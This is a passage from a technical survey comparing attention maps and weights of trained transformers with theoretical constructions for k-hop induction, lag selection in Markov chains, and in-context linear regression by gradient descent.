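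The limits are not sharp, however. On 16 hops, the four-layer network was wrong 61 percent of the time, whereas guessing among four letters would be wrong 75 percent of the time. Sanford and colleagues suggest two reasons why shallow networks did better than expected. First, the vectors were longer than the input, so a position could collect much of the preceding text and the feed-forward network could then follow the hops. Second, the small alphabet keeps the hops short. Because no letter appears twice in a row, the letter two places back equals the current one with probability 1/3. An average hop covers three positions, so four hops depend on little more than the last dozen letters.

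The results for wider networks fit the first explanation. Doubling both the vector length and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, although the construction does not need the extra width. However, the wide two-layer network has 1.6 million parameters, compared with 0.6 million for the narrow three-layer network.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, went well beyond these limits with strings of 256 letters, also from an alphabet of four. Three layers reached 97.2 percent accuracy on 16 hops, and six layers reached 99.6 percent on 32. With doubling alone, three layers could follow only two hops and six layers only 16, so these networks must have used something else, at least in part. A single layer applied six times did about as well as six separate layers, with 99.9 percent on 16 hops and 99.5 percent on 32. Repeated weights suit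 the doubling construction, in which every layer from the third on performs the same operation, but they would also suit other step-by-step methods.

### Scoring the attention maps

To compare an attention map $A$ with a predicted map $B$, Sanford and colleagues compute

$$\langle A, B \rangle = \frac{\lVert A \odot B \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A \rVert_F \, \lVert B \rVert_F},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices cell by cell and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The predicted map for $\text{find}^j$ has a 1 in row $i$ at position $\text{find}^j(i)$ and is blank in rows where the chain has ended. Identical maps score 1. If a head puts all its weight on one position per row, its score is roughly the share of rows it gets right. Because every hop moves back by at least one position, the predicted maps for different $j$ never share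 a cell. A head that follows $\text{find}^3$ perfectly scores 0 against $\text{find}^4$.

To interpret a score, we need to know what an unrelated head would get, such as one that attends evenly to all positions up to the current one in a string of length 100. Row $i$ of $A$ contains $i$ entries of $1/i$, so $\lVert A \rVert_F^2 = \sum 1/i \approx 5.19$. If every row had a target, $\lVert A \odot B \rVert_F^2$ would be $\sum 1/i^2 \approx 1.63$ and $\lVert B \rVert_F$ would be 10, giving a score of $1.63 / (2.28 \times 10)$, or about 0.07. Most of this comes from the first few rows, which usually have no target. With those rows blank, the score against $\text{find}^1$ falls to about 0.01.

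A head that always attends to the previous position does much better, scoring about 1/3 against $\text{find}^1$, because $\text{find}^1(i) = i - 1$ whenever the letter two places back equals the current one. A score of 0.3 is therefore not evidence of induction.

The score also has a ceiling below 1 for long chains. Rows where the chain has ended have no target, but softmax still assigns weight in them, which increases $\lVert A \rVert_F$. A chain of $j$ hops has ended in about $3j + 1$ rows on average. A perfect head therefore scores about 0.87 on $\text{find}^8$ and about 0.71 on $\text{find}^{16}$.

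### Where the trained heads attended

Sanford and colleagues first inspected six attention maps of the six-layer network, one per layer, on a single input with $k = 16$. The head in layer 1 attended to the previous position, as in the construction. The others compare as follows:

| Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction attends to | find¹ | find¹ | find² | find⁴ | find⁸ |
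| Trained head attends to | find¹ | find¹ | find² | find³ | find⁸ |
| Construction stores afterwards | find¹ | find² | find⁴ | find⁸ | find¹⁶ |

The trained heads' attention matches the construction's in every layer except layer 5. Comparing it with the stored pointers instead would have shown a match only in layer 2. These heads showed the same roles in scores averaged over ten inputs.

But the six heads cannot be the whole mechanism. After layer 4, each position holds pointers for up to four hops. A head that attends to $\text{find}^3$ in layer 5 can extend this to seven hops at most, yet the head in layer 6 attends to $\text{find}^8$. If the network works by following pointers, another of the four heads in layer 5 must supply the pointer for the eighth hop.

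The four-layer network on four hops matched the construction more clearly. Its heads in layers 2 and 3 followed $\text{find}^1$ and those in layer 4 followed $\text{find}^2$, exactly as predicted. The same network mostly failed on inputs with $k = 16$. On these inputs, a head in layer 2 still followed $\text{find}^1$, but no head in the deeper layers strongly matched any $\text{find}^j$.

Some heads changed their role depending on $k$. One head in layer 6 followed $\text{find}^1$, $\text{find}^3$, $\text{find}^5$ or $\text{find}^7$. The theorem doesn't cover this because it provides a separate network for each $k$, whereas the trained network reads $k$ from the input and has to adjust its jumps.

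This evidence comes from few networks. Sanford and colleagues list 20 networks, one for each combination of depth, width and amount of data. For those trained on unlimited data, they report scores only for the two narrow networks with four and six layers, on ten inputs per value of $k$. They also ran no causal tests. Layers 2 and 3 of the construction can't be distinguished from the maps alone, because they attend to the same positions but copy different things.

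### One hop at a time

The same architecture can also learn a slower method. When Sanford and colleagues trained on only 1,000 stored sequences, most networks overfitted, but the six-layer network still did much better on three hops than the four-layer one. In the six-layer network, heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 followed $\text{find}^1$, which adds one hop per layer. The four-layer network had such heads in only two layers, and it did fairly well on two hops but poorly on three. Neither network had learned to double the number of hops with each layer, so the amount of training data affected which algorithm emerged.

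*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found a similar layer-by-layer lookup in a task where the links of the chain are facts learned in training. Changing the network's representation of the first intermediate entity had a strong effect in the first layer and little effect in higher layers. Doubling would be difficult in that setting because the intermediate entities do not appear in the prompt, so the network has no position where it could prepare a longer jump.

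*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) again puts the links in the prompt, which lists the edges of a 16-node cycle in random order. The network has to name the node a given number of steps from a starting node. The researchers trained probes to read the intermediate nodes from the network's activations just before the answer. In a network that applies a block of four layers eight times, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart. When the answer was four steps from the starting node, it was readable by layer 16. The researchers then replaced the activations with those from a prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. This causal test showed that the network used the intermediate nodes to reach its answer.

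An ordinary network with 32 separate layers also solved the task, but its activations looked quite different. On four-step problems, the probes found none of the later nodes in the first 25 layers, then all of them between layers 26 and 30. The probes read only one position, so they cannot show whether the network had already computed longer jumps at other positions, as doubling would require.

### A later test in which only one hop was learned

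In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested one, two and three hops as part of a larger comparison of theories with trained networks. They counted only the one-hop task as learned. A lack of depth does not explain the failures on two and three hops, because their networks had four layers and the doubling construction covers four hops in four layers.

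They trained a separate network for each $k$ and each string length from 8 to 256, using between 256 and 65,536 sequences and five seeds. To correct for guessing, they rescaled the accuracy $a$ to $(a - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b$ is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. They counted a length as solved if a network reached 90 percent on this scale, and the task as learned if any seed, with any amount of data, solved length 256.

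Networks met this standard on one hop. In 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding, networks trained on this task with strings of up to 32 letters remained accurate on strings of up to 256. Networks succeeded on two hops only at length 8, and failed on three hops at every length. The success at length 8 may be partly memorisation, because only 8,748 strings of that length exist and the largest training sets could contain nearly all of them. This makes the failure on three hops at length 8 more striking, since a network could have solved the task by memorising the strings.

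The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Sanford and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Values of k per network | 0 to 16, mixed | one |
| Positions with a training label | all | last only |
| Different training sequences | 3.2 million (also 3,000 and 1,000) | 256 to 65,536 |
| Training steps × sequences per step | 100,000 × 32 | 2,048 × 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
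| Length of input | 100 | 8 to 256 |
| Positional encoding | absolute | rotary |
| Measure | error at all positions with a target | rescaled accuracy at the last position |

The grading explains little of the failure, because 90 percent accuracy is an easier target than the 99 percent that the three-layer network reached on two hops, and choosing the best of five seeds makes success easier still. The greater sequence length is not the main obstacle either, because training already failed on two hops at length 16.

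A shortage of distinct examples is also an unlikely cause. Sanford and colleagues got nearly the same error rates from 3,000 stored sequences as from unlimited new ones. Each of the 17 values of $k$ had about 176 of the stored sequences, with about 17,000 labelled positions, fewer than the 65,536 labels in the largest training sets of Altabaa and colleagues. But the networks trained on these sequences for 100,000 steps, almost 50 times as many as in the later experiment. Counting repeats, training used about 19 million labels for each value of $k$, compared with half a million in the later experiment.

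The mixture of tasks probably helped as well, since a network that has learned one hop can build on it to learn two. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) tested this with a standard transformer that had to apply four functions in a row. The network failed when trained on this task alone but succeeded when trained on an even mixture of one, two and four functions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) used a related aid for a two-hop induction network, a loss whose target is sometimes the result of the first hop instead of the second.

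Mixing does not always help, however. In the experiments with learned facts in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, models needed 100 times the basic training budget for four hops, with or without a mixture. Gradually introducing the harder questions reduced this to five times. Models may also be able to learn long chains without easier tasks. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) trained networks only on 32 hops, with a label on the final answer, and those with repeated layers clearly outperformed shallow ones, although this was a single run.

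Labels at every position could have a similar effect to a mixture, because chains that start at different positions share many of their links. Altabaa and colleagues found that extra labels made another task learnable, that of checking whether a graph contains a given edge. In that task they also moved the question to the start of the input, and they did not try extra labels on the k-hop task.

The learning rate could also account for part of the gap. The ordinary 32-layer network of Sesodia and colleagues failed with all five seeds at 0.001, the rate Altabaa and colleagues used. It succeeded with four of the five at 0.0003 and with one at 0.0001. None of these studies changed one setting at a time on the k-hop task, so the relative importance of training time, task mixture, labels and learning rate is unknown.

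## Choosing the right lag in a Markov chain

Every position in the k-hop task has one correct answer, but the next token in a Markov chain is random, with probabilities that depend only on a fixed number of earlier tokens. In the simplest case they depend on one token, and the entry $P(a,b)$ of a transition matrix $P$ is the probability that token $a$ leads to token $b$. Researchers who generate the sequences themselves know the true probabilities and can often calculate the best possible prediction from the tokens so far. This lets them compare a trained model with both the construction and the optimum. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and the true probabilities, which is zero if the two are equal. If a trained model comes closer to the optimum than the construction does, it must compute its predictions differently.

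### Fixed dependencies

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) gave most positions in a sequence a parent, an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities for the token at the current position. The parents are the same in all sequences, but each sequence has a new transition matrix, which the network has to estimate from the prompt. If each parent is the immediately preceding position, an induction head solves the task by averaging over all tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

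They used a disentangled transformer, which has no feed-forward networks and appends each head's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. Tokens and positions enter as one-hot vectors, so every entry of the residual stream has a fixed meaning. Researchers can therefore compare weights directly, without accounting for rotations of the residual stream. Nichani and colleagues proved that the disentangled transformer is equivalent to an ordinary transformer without feed-forward networks. The drawback is that a layer with $H$ heads makes the vectors $1 + H$ times as long.

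The trained two-layer networks had large weights in only three blocks. The block in layer 1 listed each position's parent, so every position copied its parent's token. The block in layer 2 was close to an identity matrix, which made the last position attend to all positions whose parent's token matched the last position's token. The third block passed the result to the output. Nichani and colleagues wrote their construction in this form after observing the weights, so the match is not an independent prediction. But the same pattern appeared for several other arrangements of parents, and a match between weights holds for every input, not only the few whose attention maps are compared.

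They also proved that training reaches this solution in a simplified model that keeps only the two attention blocks and trains them one after the other. After training, layer 1 gives each position's parent a weight of at least $1 - O(1/T)$ in sequences of length $T$. At the start, the gradient for the score between two positions depends on how informative one token is about the other. Any other earlier token is related to the current one only through the parent, so it is less informative, and the parent's score grows fastest. The proof relies on a favourable start in which the layer-2 block is a small multiple of the identity matrix, so it already matches equal tokens.

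In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) tracked two-layer networks as they trained on chains with two or three different tokens. The networks first predicted equal probabilities, then used the frequency of each token in the sequence, and after a plateau switched abruptly to the frequencies of pairs. By the end of training, their attention matched the induction-head construction. Shortly before the switch, however, layer 1 favoured positions an odd number of steps back, although only the previous position is useful. An attention map from that moment would have suggested a different algorithm. Networks learned much faster on data in which single-token frequencies were uninformative, so the simpler solution probably delays the correct one.

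*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) reports similar stages in a single layer. In its task, the next token depends on several groups of past positions of unequal importance. All heads first attended to the most important group, and then individual heads moved to the others. With less training data, the networks completed fewer stages. In the main experiments, each head consistently ended up with its own group, although other ways of dividing the positions among heads would also have fitted the data.

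### A lag that varies between sequences

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses one transition matrix for all sequences and varies the lag instead. Each token depends only on the token $k$ steps back, and $k$ is drawn for each sequence from a set $\mathcal{K}$ such as {1, 2, 3}. The network has to infer $k$ from the tokens. It could instead estimate how each combination of three tokens continues, but an alphabet of five gives 125 combinations, too many to estimate reliably from a sequence of 128 tokens.

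The best predictor is Bayesian averaging, which makes one prediction per lag and weights each by the probability of that lag given the sequence. If all lags are equally likely in advance, the weight of lag $k$ is proportional to the product of $P(x_{i-k}, x_i)$ over all positions $i$ after the first few. Maximum likelihood uses only the lag with the largest product. The two methods agree on long sequences, but Bayesian averaging does better on short ones because it accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the lag.

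The construction has three layers. In layer 1, position $i$ attends only to the positions that are a candidate lag away, and the score for lag $k$ is $\log P(x_{i-k}, x_i)$. Softmax undoes the logarithm and divides by the total, so the attention weight is

$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{P(x_{i-k}, x_i)}{\sum_{l \in \mathcal{K}} P(x_{i-l}, x_i)} .$$

Suppose the candidates are lags 1 and 2, and the current token has probability 0.6 given the token one step back and 0.2 given the token two steps back. Then lag 1 gets a share of 0.75 and lag 2 gets a share of 0.25.

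Layer 2 averages these shares over the past, but layer 1 stores each share in a slot numbered by the position it came from, not by the lag. With lags 1, 2 and 3, position 10 fills slots 9, 8 and 7, and position 9 fills slots 8, 7 and 6. If one head averaged positions 10 and 9, slot 8 would mix position 10's share for lag 2 with position 9's share for lag 1. The construction avoids this with three heads that each attend to every third position. From position 10, the first head attends to positions 10, 7 and 4, the second to 9 and 6, and the third to 8 and 5. All heads skip the first three positions because they contain no information about the lag.

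In layer 3, the last position $T$ adds up the shares for each lag and attends to the position from which that lag would generate the next token, $T - k + 1$. Its attention weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\beta \bar p_k}}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{K}} e^{\beta \bar p_m}}, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{1}{T - \hat k} \sum_{i = \hat k + 1}^{T} \tilde p_{i,k},$$

where $\hat k$ is the largest lag and $\beta$ sets how sharply the head chooses. With two lags, averages of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\beta = 20$, the better lag gets $e^{12}/(e^{12}+e^{8})$, or about 0.98. The output matrix contains $P$ and converts the copied token into probabilities for the next one. D'Angelo and colleagues call the mechanism a selective induction head. Instead of matching tokens, it chooses how far back to copy from.

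| Layer | Computes | Predicted attention map for lags 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | each lag's share | first three diagonals below the main one, with weights that depend on the tokens |
| 2 | average share of each lag | every third diagonal, a different set for each head, with equal weights |
| 3 | copy from the best lag | one of three diagonals, starting with the main one |

The formula differs from Bayesian averaging because its weights don't depend on the amount of evidence. Averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same $w_k$ after ten tokens as after a hundred, whereas Bayesian weights would favor the better lag more strongly after a hundred. D'Angelo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100 in their experiments, so even averages of 0.52 and 0.48 give the better lag a weight of 0.98. This brings the construction close to maximum likelihood.

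The construction chooses the right lag on long sequences only if that lag has the largest expected share. For two lags, this follows from a short calculation. Let $p_s$ be the probability of token $s$ after the token at the true lag, and $q_s$ its probability after the token at the other lag. The true lag's expected share exceeds the other's by

$$\sum_s p_s \frac{p_s - q_s}{p_s + q_s} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s \frac{(p_s - q_s)^2}{p_s + q_s},$$

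which is never negative. D'Angelo and colleagues also proved the claim for lags whose tokens are independent of one another, but not in general. They tested it with 12 lags and 1,000 random transition matrices, and the true lag had the largest share every time.

### Trained models against the optimum

D'Angelo and colleagues trained three-layer disentangled and standard transformers on fresh sequences of 128 tokens and measured the KL divergence at each position. With enough heads in layer 2, the construction performed as well as maximum likelihood, and both kinds of trained model matched it. Two-layer networks failed with every tested combination of one or three heads per layer, and using more than three layers did not improve performance.

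Two-layer models fail, which is consistent with the construction but does not prove that three layers are necessary. D'Angelo and colleagues describe the failing models as attention-only, and feed-forward networks can sometimes replace an attention layer, as in the constructions for longer contexts below.

The number of heads provides a more specific test. For five consecutive lags, the construction needs five heads in layer 2. Trained networks improved as the number of heads rose to five and then stopped improving, as predicted. With fewer heads, the construction still works but discards data. For lags 1, 2 and 3, for example, a single head uses only about 42 of the 125 informative positions.

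Trained networks with a single head in layer 2 did better than the single-head construction, so they must have combined the shares more efficiently. D'Angelo and colleagues could not determine how, but for two lags they found a different third layer that lets one head use all the data. Here the trained networks came closer to Bayesian averaging than to maximum likelihood on short sequences. The construction with a large $\beta$ therefore describes the networks' choice of lag better on long sequences than on short ones.

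### Which layers match

D'Angelo and colleagues compared the attention maps of a trained standard transformer, a trained disentangled transformer and the construction on a sequence with lag 3, where the possible lags were 3, 5 and 7. They judged similarity by eye, without a score like the one for the k-hop task. The maps for layers 1 and 3 were nearly identical. In layer 1, the trained weights also reflected the probabilities in $P$, and in layer 3, nearly all the attention went to the position for the correct lag. The trained networks' layer 2 maps also had diagonals, but arranged differently, which D'Angelo and colleagues attribute to the many valid ways of combining the shares. Layer 2 is still listed as similar in the figure's caption, so whether it matches the construction depends on how strictly one compares.

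The experiments support the construction's general sequence of steps, but not its method of averaging. In layer 1, the trained networks compare each token with those at the candidate lags, and in layer 3 they copy from the correct one. Many algorithms for this task would include these two steps. The algorithms differ in how they combine the evidence in between, and in layer 2, where this happens, the trained maps differ from the prediction.

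The standard transformers also cannot store the shares exactly as the construction does. The construction needs a separate slot for each of the 128 positions, and with three heads in layer 2 its final vectors have 2,128 entries. Standard transformers with vectors of length 64 performed just as well, so they must have used a more compact format, a difference that attention maps do not show.

A later construction shows more clearly why layer 2 is important. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied a task in which each token's lag is drawn at random, with probabilities that differ between sequences. A sequence with a single lag is the special case in which one of these probabilities is 1. Their construction also has three layers and computes the same weights $w_k$, but it needs only one head per layer. The values in layer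 1 contain the distance between the two positions, so the network can store each share under its lag from the start. Layer 2 can then take a plain average over all informative positions without mixing up the lags.

The two constructions predict the same attention maps in layers 1 and 3 but different ones in layer 2, so the maps that matched in the earlier experiment are not evidence for one over the other. The networks in that experiment encoded absolute positions, so their values could not contain distances as they do in the simpler construction, and that construction does not directly explain how the networks worked. It does show that a transformer can compute the same prediction without a striped map in layer 2.

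D'Angelo and Flammarion also explain why the formula works well although it is not Bayesian averaging. The formula is one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to probabilities. Starting from equal weights, mirror descent multiplies each weight by the exponential of a step size times the gradient of the log-likelihood. At equal weights, this gradient is proportional to the sum of the lag's shares, so one step gives the formula above. They prove that, with a suitable step size, the result agrees with Bayesian averaging to first order when there is little evidence. On longer sequences the two differ, and a few more steps reduce the gap. In their experiments, the predictions and attention maps of trained three-layer networks closely matched the construction, and deeper networks performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

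### Fewer layers for longer contexts

In a chain of order $k$, the next token depends on all of the last $k$ tokens. The standard way to estimate its probabilities is to find every earlier place where the same $k$ tokens occurred and count what followed. Nichani and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that does this with $k$ heads in the first layer, each copying the token from a different distance back. In their experiments with two and three parents per position, each trained head learned one parent, as predicted. This suggested that the number of heads has to grow with $k$. Edelman and colleagues found the same limit in training, where networks with one head per layer did no better on order-2 chains than a prediction from the last token alone.

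Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, got a different result with longer training. Networks with two layers and one head per layer learned chains up to order 4, and networks with three layers learned order 8, the highest order tested. The construction with $k$ heads cannot explain this, so Rajaraman and colleagues looked for other constructions.

Their first alternative uses attention alone and doubles its reach with each layer, as in the k-hop construction. Layer 1 combines each token with its predecessor, layer 2 combines two such pairs, and so on, until a final layer compares the contexts. Rajaraman and colleagues give the number of layers as $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$, but this seems to leave out the final layer, because the formula gives one layer for $k = 1$ and their construction for that case has two. Their second alternative uses feed-forward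 networks and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, and needs three layers for any $k$.

The three-layer construction stores the whole context as one weighted average of tokens. The weights grow by a factor of 3 with each step back, because an even average would be the same for "ab" and "ba". The last layer then compares this vector with those for the contexts preceding earlier positions to find a match. The vectors must be normalised to equal length first, or a wrong context could score higher than the exact match. In the context "ab", for example, the older token a has weight 3/4 and b has weight 1/4. The dot product of this vector with itself is 0.625, but its dot product with the vector for "aa" is 0.75. After normalisation, the exact match scores 1 and "aa" scores 0.95.

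The first two layers compute two such averages, one that includes the current token and one that starts with the token before it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives a two-layer construction in which attention computes only the second average and the feed-forward network derives the first from it. For order 3, the tokens one, two and three steps back have weights 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. The oldest token outweighs the other two combined, so the feed-forward network can identify it with a threshold, subtract it and add the current token.

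| Layers | Heads in layer 1 | Uses feed-forward networks | Predicted attention in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $k$ | no | one earlier position per head |
| about $\log_2 k + 1$ | 1 | no | current and previous position |
| 3 | 1 | yes | current position and the $k-1$ before it, with rising weights |
| 2 | 2 | yes | as in the three-layer version, plus a second head shifted back by one |
| 2 | 1 | yes | the $k$ previous positions, with rising weights |

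A trained network with two layers and one head per layer supports the last row. On chains of order 3, its layer-1 attention increased over the first three positions back and then dropped to zero, and its second layer resembled the predicted search for matching contexts. Other steeply rising weights would also preserve the order of the tokens, so this is evidence for the general pattern but not for the specific factor of 3. The attention maps also don't show whether the feed-forward network performs the subtraction.

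All these constructions count only exact matches, which is unreliable when the sequence is short. With an alphabet of five and 64 tokens, a given pair occurs only two or three times on average. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that the two-layer construction with $k$ heads can make better predictions with less sharp attention. In the simplest version, a position whose preceding context agrees with the current one in $r$ tokens receives attention in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$. For order 2 and $\beta = 3$, positions with full, partial and no agreement receive attention in a ratio of about 403 : 20 : 1. If the exact context has not occurred before, the partial matches determine the prediction. A beginning-of-sequence symbol also helps, because attention to it has the same effect as adding a constant to every count.

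The best method depends on the data, so the construction predicts different attention maps for different tasks. On order-2 chains with unrelated probabilities for each context, trained networks without the symbol spread their attention over partial matches, while networks with it attended to exact matches and the symbol. The researchers then made contexts with the same most recent token behave similarly, which makes partial matches informative, and trained networks attended to partial matches even when the symbol was present. The attention maps changed with the data as predicted, which is stronger evidence than agreement on a single task. On the data with related contexts, a construction with only two adjustable numbers, one for each token of the context, predicted as well as the fully trained networks. The trained networks gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match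 on the older one, as expected from how the researchers generated the data.

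## Linear regression in the prompt: comparing weights and outputs

A prompt for in-context linear regression contains pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ from a linear function $y = Wx$ that changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict the output for a new input $x_q$. For the earlier tasks, a construction specifies which positions a head should attend to. Here every pair contributes to the answer, so an attention map has no distinctive pattern to look for. Researchers have instead compared the predictions of trained and constructed networks, and sometimes their weights.

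### One step of gradient descent in one layer

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known construction. Ordinary training uses gradient descent to adjust the transformer's weights over many prompts. Within a single prompt, the trained transformer then imitates gradient descent on a small linear model, using the pairs in that prompt as training data.

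If the linear model has weights $W$, one step of size $\eta$ on the mean squared error changes them by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

Starting from $W = 0$, the prediction for the new input after this step is

$$\hat y = \Delta W\, x_q = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

This has the form of a linear attention head, with $x_i \cdot x_q$ as the score and $y_i$ as the value. Linear attention is attention without the softmax, so the scores can be negative and need not sum to one. In the construction, each token holds one pair, and the last token holds $x_q$ and a 0 in place of the unknown output. The query and key matrices keep $x$ and drop $y$, the value matrix keeps $-y$, and a final matrix multiplies the sum by $\eta/N$. The layer therefore writes $-\hat y$ into the slot that held the 0, and the readout reverses the sign.

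For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.4, the scores are $1 \cdot 3 = 3$ and $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, and the values are $-2$ and $-4$. The weighted sum is $-6 - 24 = -30$. Multiplying by $0.4/2$ gives $-6$, and reversing the sign gives the prediction 6, which is correct for $y = 2x$. One step reaches the exact answer only because 0.4 is the reciprocal of the mean squared input, 2.5. For the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the prediction would be 12 instead of 6 with the same step size.

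The layer also subtracts the new prediction from each example's $y_i$, which leaves the part that the linear model doesn't yet explain. In the first example, both outputs become 0. A second layer of the same kind can continue from these remainders, so $K$ layers can perform $K$ steps.

### Comparing outputs

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten input-output pairs, where each input was ten random numbers between −1 and 1. Every training step used new linear functions. The construction's only free parameter was its step size, and they chose the value with the lowest error on 10,000 tasks. They then compared the trained layer with the constructed one on 10,000 validation tasks.

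They measured the difference between the two layers' predictions and the derivative of each prediction with respect to the query $x_q$. Because both layers are linear in $x_q$, this derivative is the weight vector that the layer has in effect inferred from the prompt. If the two vectors are equal, the layers agree on every query for that prompt, whereas agreement on a single query could be chance. The predictions and the vectors agreed almost perfectly, and both layers had the same loss of about 0.2.

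This is stronger evidence than agreement between two accurate networks, because both layers make large errors. With ten examples in ten dimensions, even the best single step still has about half the expected squared error of always predicting zero, so an exact solver would have made very different predictions.

The agreement also held on data unlike the training data. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of the inputs or enlarged the weights of the hidden function, the error of both layers rose in the same way. They also applied each layer repeatedly, although training involved only one application. With full updates, both diverged quickly, but with each update multiplied by 0.75, both steadily reduced the error over 50 repetitions. But a layer trained on a fixed set of 128 tasks did not align with gradient descent, whereas one trained on 8,192 tasks did.

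### Different weights, same function

Comparing the weights directly is harder because many different weights give the same function. A linear attention layer depends on its four matrices only through the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value matrix and output projection. Rotating the queries and keys together changes both matrices but not their product. Doubling one product and halving the other also leaves the function unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. Rotations of the residual stream are not a problem here, because the numbers enter the network directly and each coordinate keeps its meaning, as in the disentangled transformer of Nichani and colleagues.

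Von Oswald and colleagues therefore compared the two products and corrected for scale. They divided the trained query-key product by the average of its diagonal entries and multiplied the other product by the same number. After this correction, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. The researchers then averaged the two sets of products, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers.

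The interpolation test needs this correction because, without it, two layers that compute exactly the same function can fail. Suppose the trained layer matches the construction except that one product is doubled and the other halved. Averaging the two layers' weights gives factors of 1.5 and 0.75, whose product is 1.125, so the predictions come out 12.5 percent too large. If both signs are reversed instead, the averages are zero, and so is every prediction.

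With softmax, a change of sign also affects the attention map. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, studied a different task, in which the input is a two-word command such as "red cylinder" and a grid of 36 cells, some containing coloured shapes. The model has to pick the cell that fits the command. A transformer with one layer, one head and no feed-forward network solved this perfectly, even for red circles, which had never appeared in training. In the trained network, the score for cell $i$ was approximately

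$$L_i \approx 2 + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{command}} \alpha_{ij}\, s_j ,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from the cell to a command word and $s_j$ is a number that depends only on the word. A matrix of query-key products for all pairs of tokens determines the attention. In the learned matrix, the column for "red" had high entries for red objects and the column for "cylinder" had high entries for cylinders. A red cylinder therefore matches twice and gets the highest score. Sikarwar and colleagues simplified this matrix into a construction, which was also perfectly accurate. Since they derived it from the trained network, the resemblance does not test a prediction made in advance, but the construction's accuracy shows that the simplified pattern is sufficient.

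In some training runs, the numbers $s_j$ were negative, so the correct cell had to attend least to the command words instead of most. Both kinds of network solve the task by matching attributes, but their attention patterns are opposite. Someone who compared only attention maps with the construction would wrongly conclude that one kind works in an entirely different way.

### More layers and softmax attention

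With more than one layer, trained networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce this with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs in each step:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j .$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of all example inputs and $\gamma$ is one more adjustable number. Gradient descent is slow when the data vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step small enough for the widest direction is too small for the narrowest. The transformation shrinks the wide directions by changing each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. For prompts with 25 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.712 across 10,000 tasks, and the trained network's $\gamma$ was 0.099. The new eigenvalues lie between about 0.095 and 1.5, which reduces the ratio of largest to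 smallest from about 80 to 16.

| Trained network | Closest algorithm | Agreement of outputs | Agreement of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | one gradient step | almost perfect | yes, after rescaling |
| One linear layer applied twice | two steps of GD++ | almost perfect | yes, after rescaling |
| Five different linear layers | five steps of GD++, tuned separately | almost perfect | averaging works only for some seeds |
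| One softmax layer, one head | one gradient step | much weaker | – |
| One softmax layer, two heads | one gradient step | good but less exact | approximately, when the heads are added |

The evidence is weaker for the five-layer network than for the single layer. GD++ has ten adjustable numbers in this comparison, two for each layer. The network's loss is also close to zero, and all methods with such low loss make almost the same predictions on ordinary test data. Tests on shifted data can still distinguish them, and in those tests the match worsened far from the training range.

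A single softmax head could not match a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues explain this with the approximation $e^s \approx 1 + s$ for small scores $s$. The gradient step needs weights proportional to $s$, but softmax adds a constant to each. Subtracting a second head's output from the first's can cancel the constant. The trained two-head layer did something close to this. The unwanted off-diagonal entries in its two query-key matrices had opposite signs, and they almost disappeared when von Oswald and colleagues added the matrices, each scaled by its head's output weight. Two heads still did not quite reach the loss of gradient descent, and layer normalisation made the match worse.

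The construction needs $x_i$ and $y_i$ in the same token, but prompts usually list them one after the other. Von Oswald and colleagues trained two layers on such prompts, and the loss fell to that of one gradient step, not two. Just before the loss fell, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer joins each $x_i$ with its $y_i$, much like the first layer of an induction head. The training worked only with softmax in the first layer.

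### Proofs about the trained weights

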